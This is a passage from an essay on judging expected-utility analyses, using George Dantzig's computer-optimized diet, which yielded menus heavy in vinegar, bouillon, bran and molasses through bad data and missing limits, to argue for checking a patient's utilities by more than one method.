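It is hard to tell from results whether an analysis has helped. A patient who dies in surgery may still have chosen well, since the table included a 10% risk of death. Comparing large groups of patients would show who lived longer, but not who chose well, because people who feel differently about pain and risk should choose different treatments. To judge their choices, a researcher would need to know their utilities, and would have to decide how to ask for them. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches* points out that it is hard to help people make better decisions without first understanding how they make them now.

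Some bad advice is easy to recognize, though. George Dantzig invented the simplex method, a procedure for finding the best plan that satisfies a set of limits. When his doctor told him to lose weight in the early 1950s, Dantzig decided to let a computer at the RAND Corporation choose his meals from over 500 foods, as he recalls in *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990). He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day and, because diets had always left him hungry, told the computer to maximize fullness. He measured this by the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

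The first menu was odd but edible, apart from the 500 gallons of vinegar that Vaniver mentioned. His data listed vinegar as containing no water, so by his measure every gallon made him fuller. He removed it, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day, because he hadn't set a limit on salt. He tried four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. After he limited the cubes to three, the menu included two pounds of bran a day, and after he limited the bran, it included two pounds of molasses.

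An expected utility calculation can go wrong in the same way, although Dantzig's problem involved no probabilities. Each menu correctly solved the problem he had given the computer, and his stated preferences were consistent. The vinegar came from a false figure, the bouillon from a missing limit, and the bran and molasses from treating dry weight as a measure of fullness. He and his wife Anne noticed these faults only because they looked at the menus and found them absurd.

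Our patient should look at her recommendation in the same way. If taking the medication strikes her as clearly wrong, she may have left something out, such as how her pain affects her children. But she may just be frightened of more years in pain, and the analysis was supposed to help her think past such reactions. Vaniver suggested a check that doesn't rely on her reaction to the recommendation. Besides judging gambles and extrapolating from them, she can list the things she wants from life and work out how she would trade one against another. If both methods give a value near 0.7 for continued pain, she has more reason to trust the figure.

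Dantzig's earlier work on diets suggests that the calculation may matter less than the inputs. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the cheapest adequate diet, which cost $39.69 a year. The economist George Stigler had already come within 24 cents of that by an informal method. Dantzig's wife, Anne, used an even less formal one. After the menu with molasses, she told him that the menus contained some good ideas and put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.
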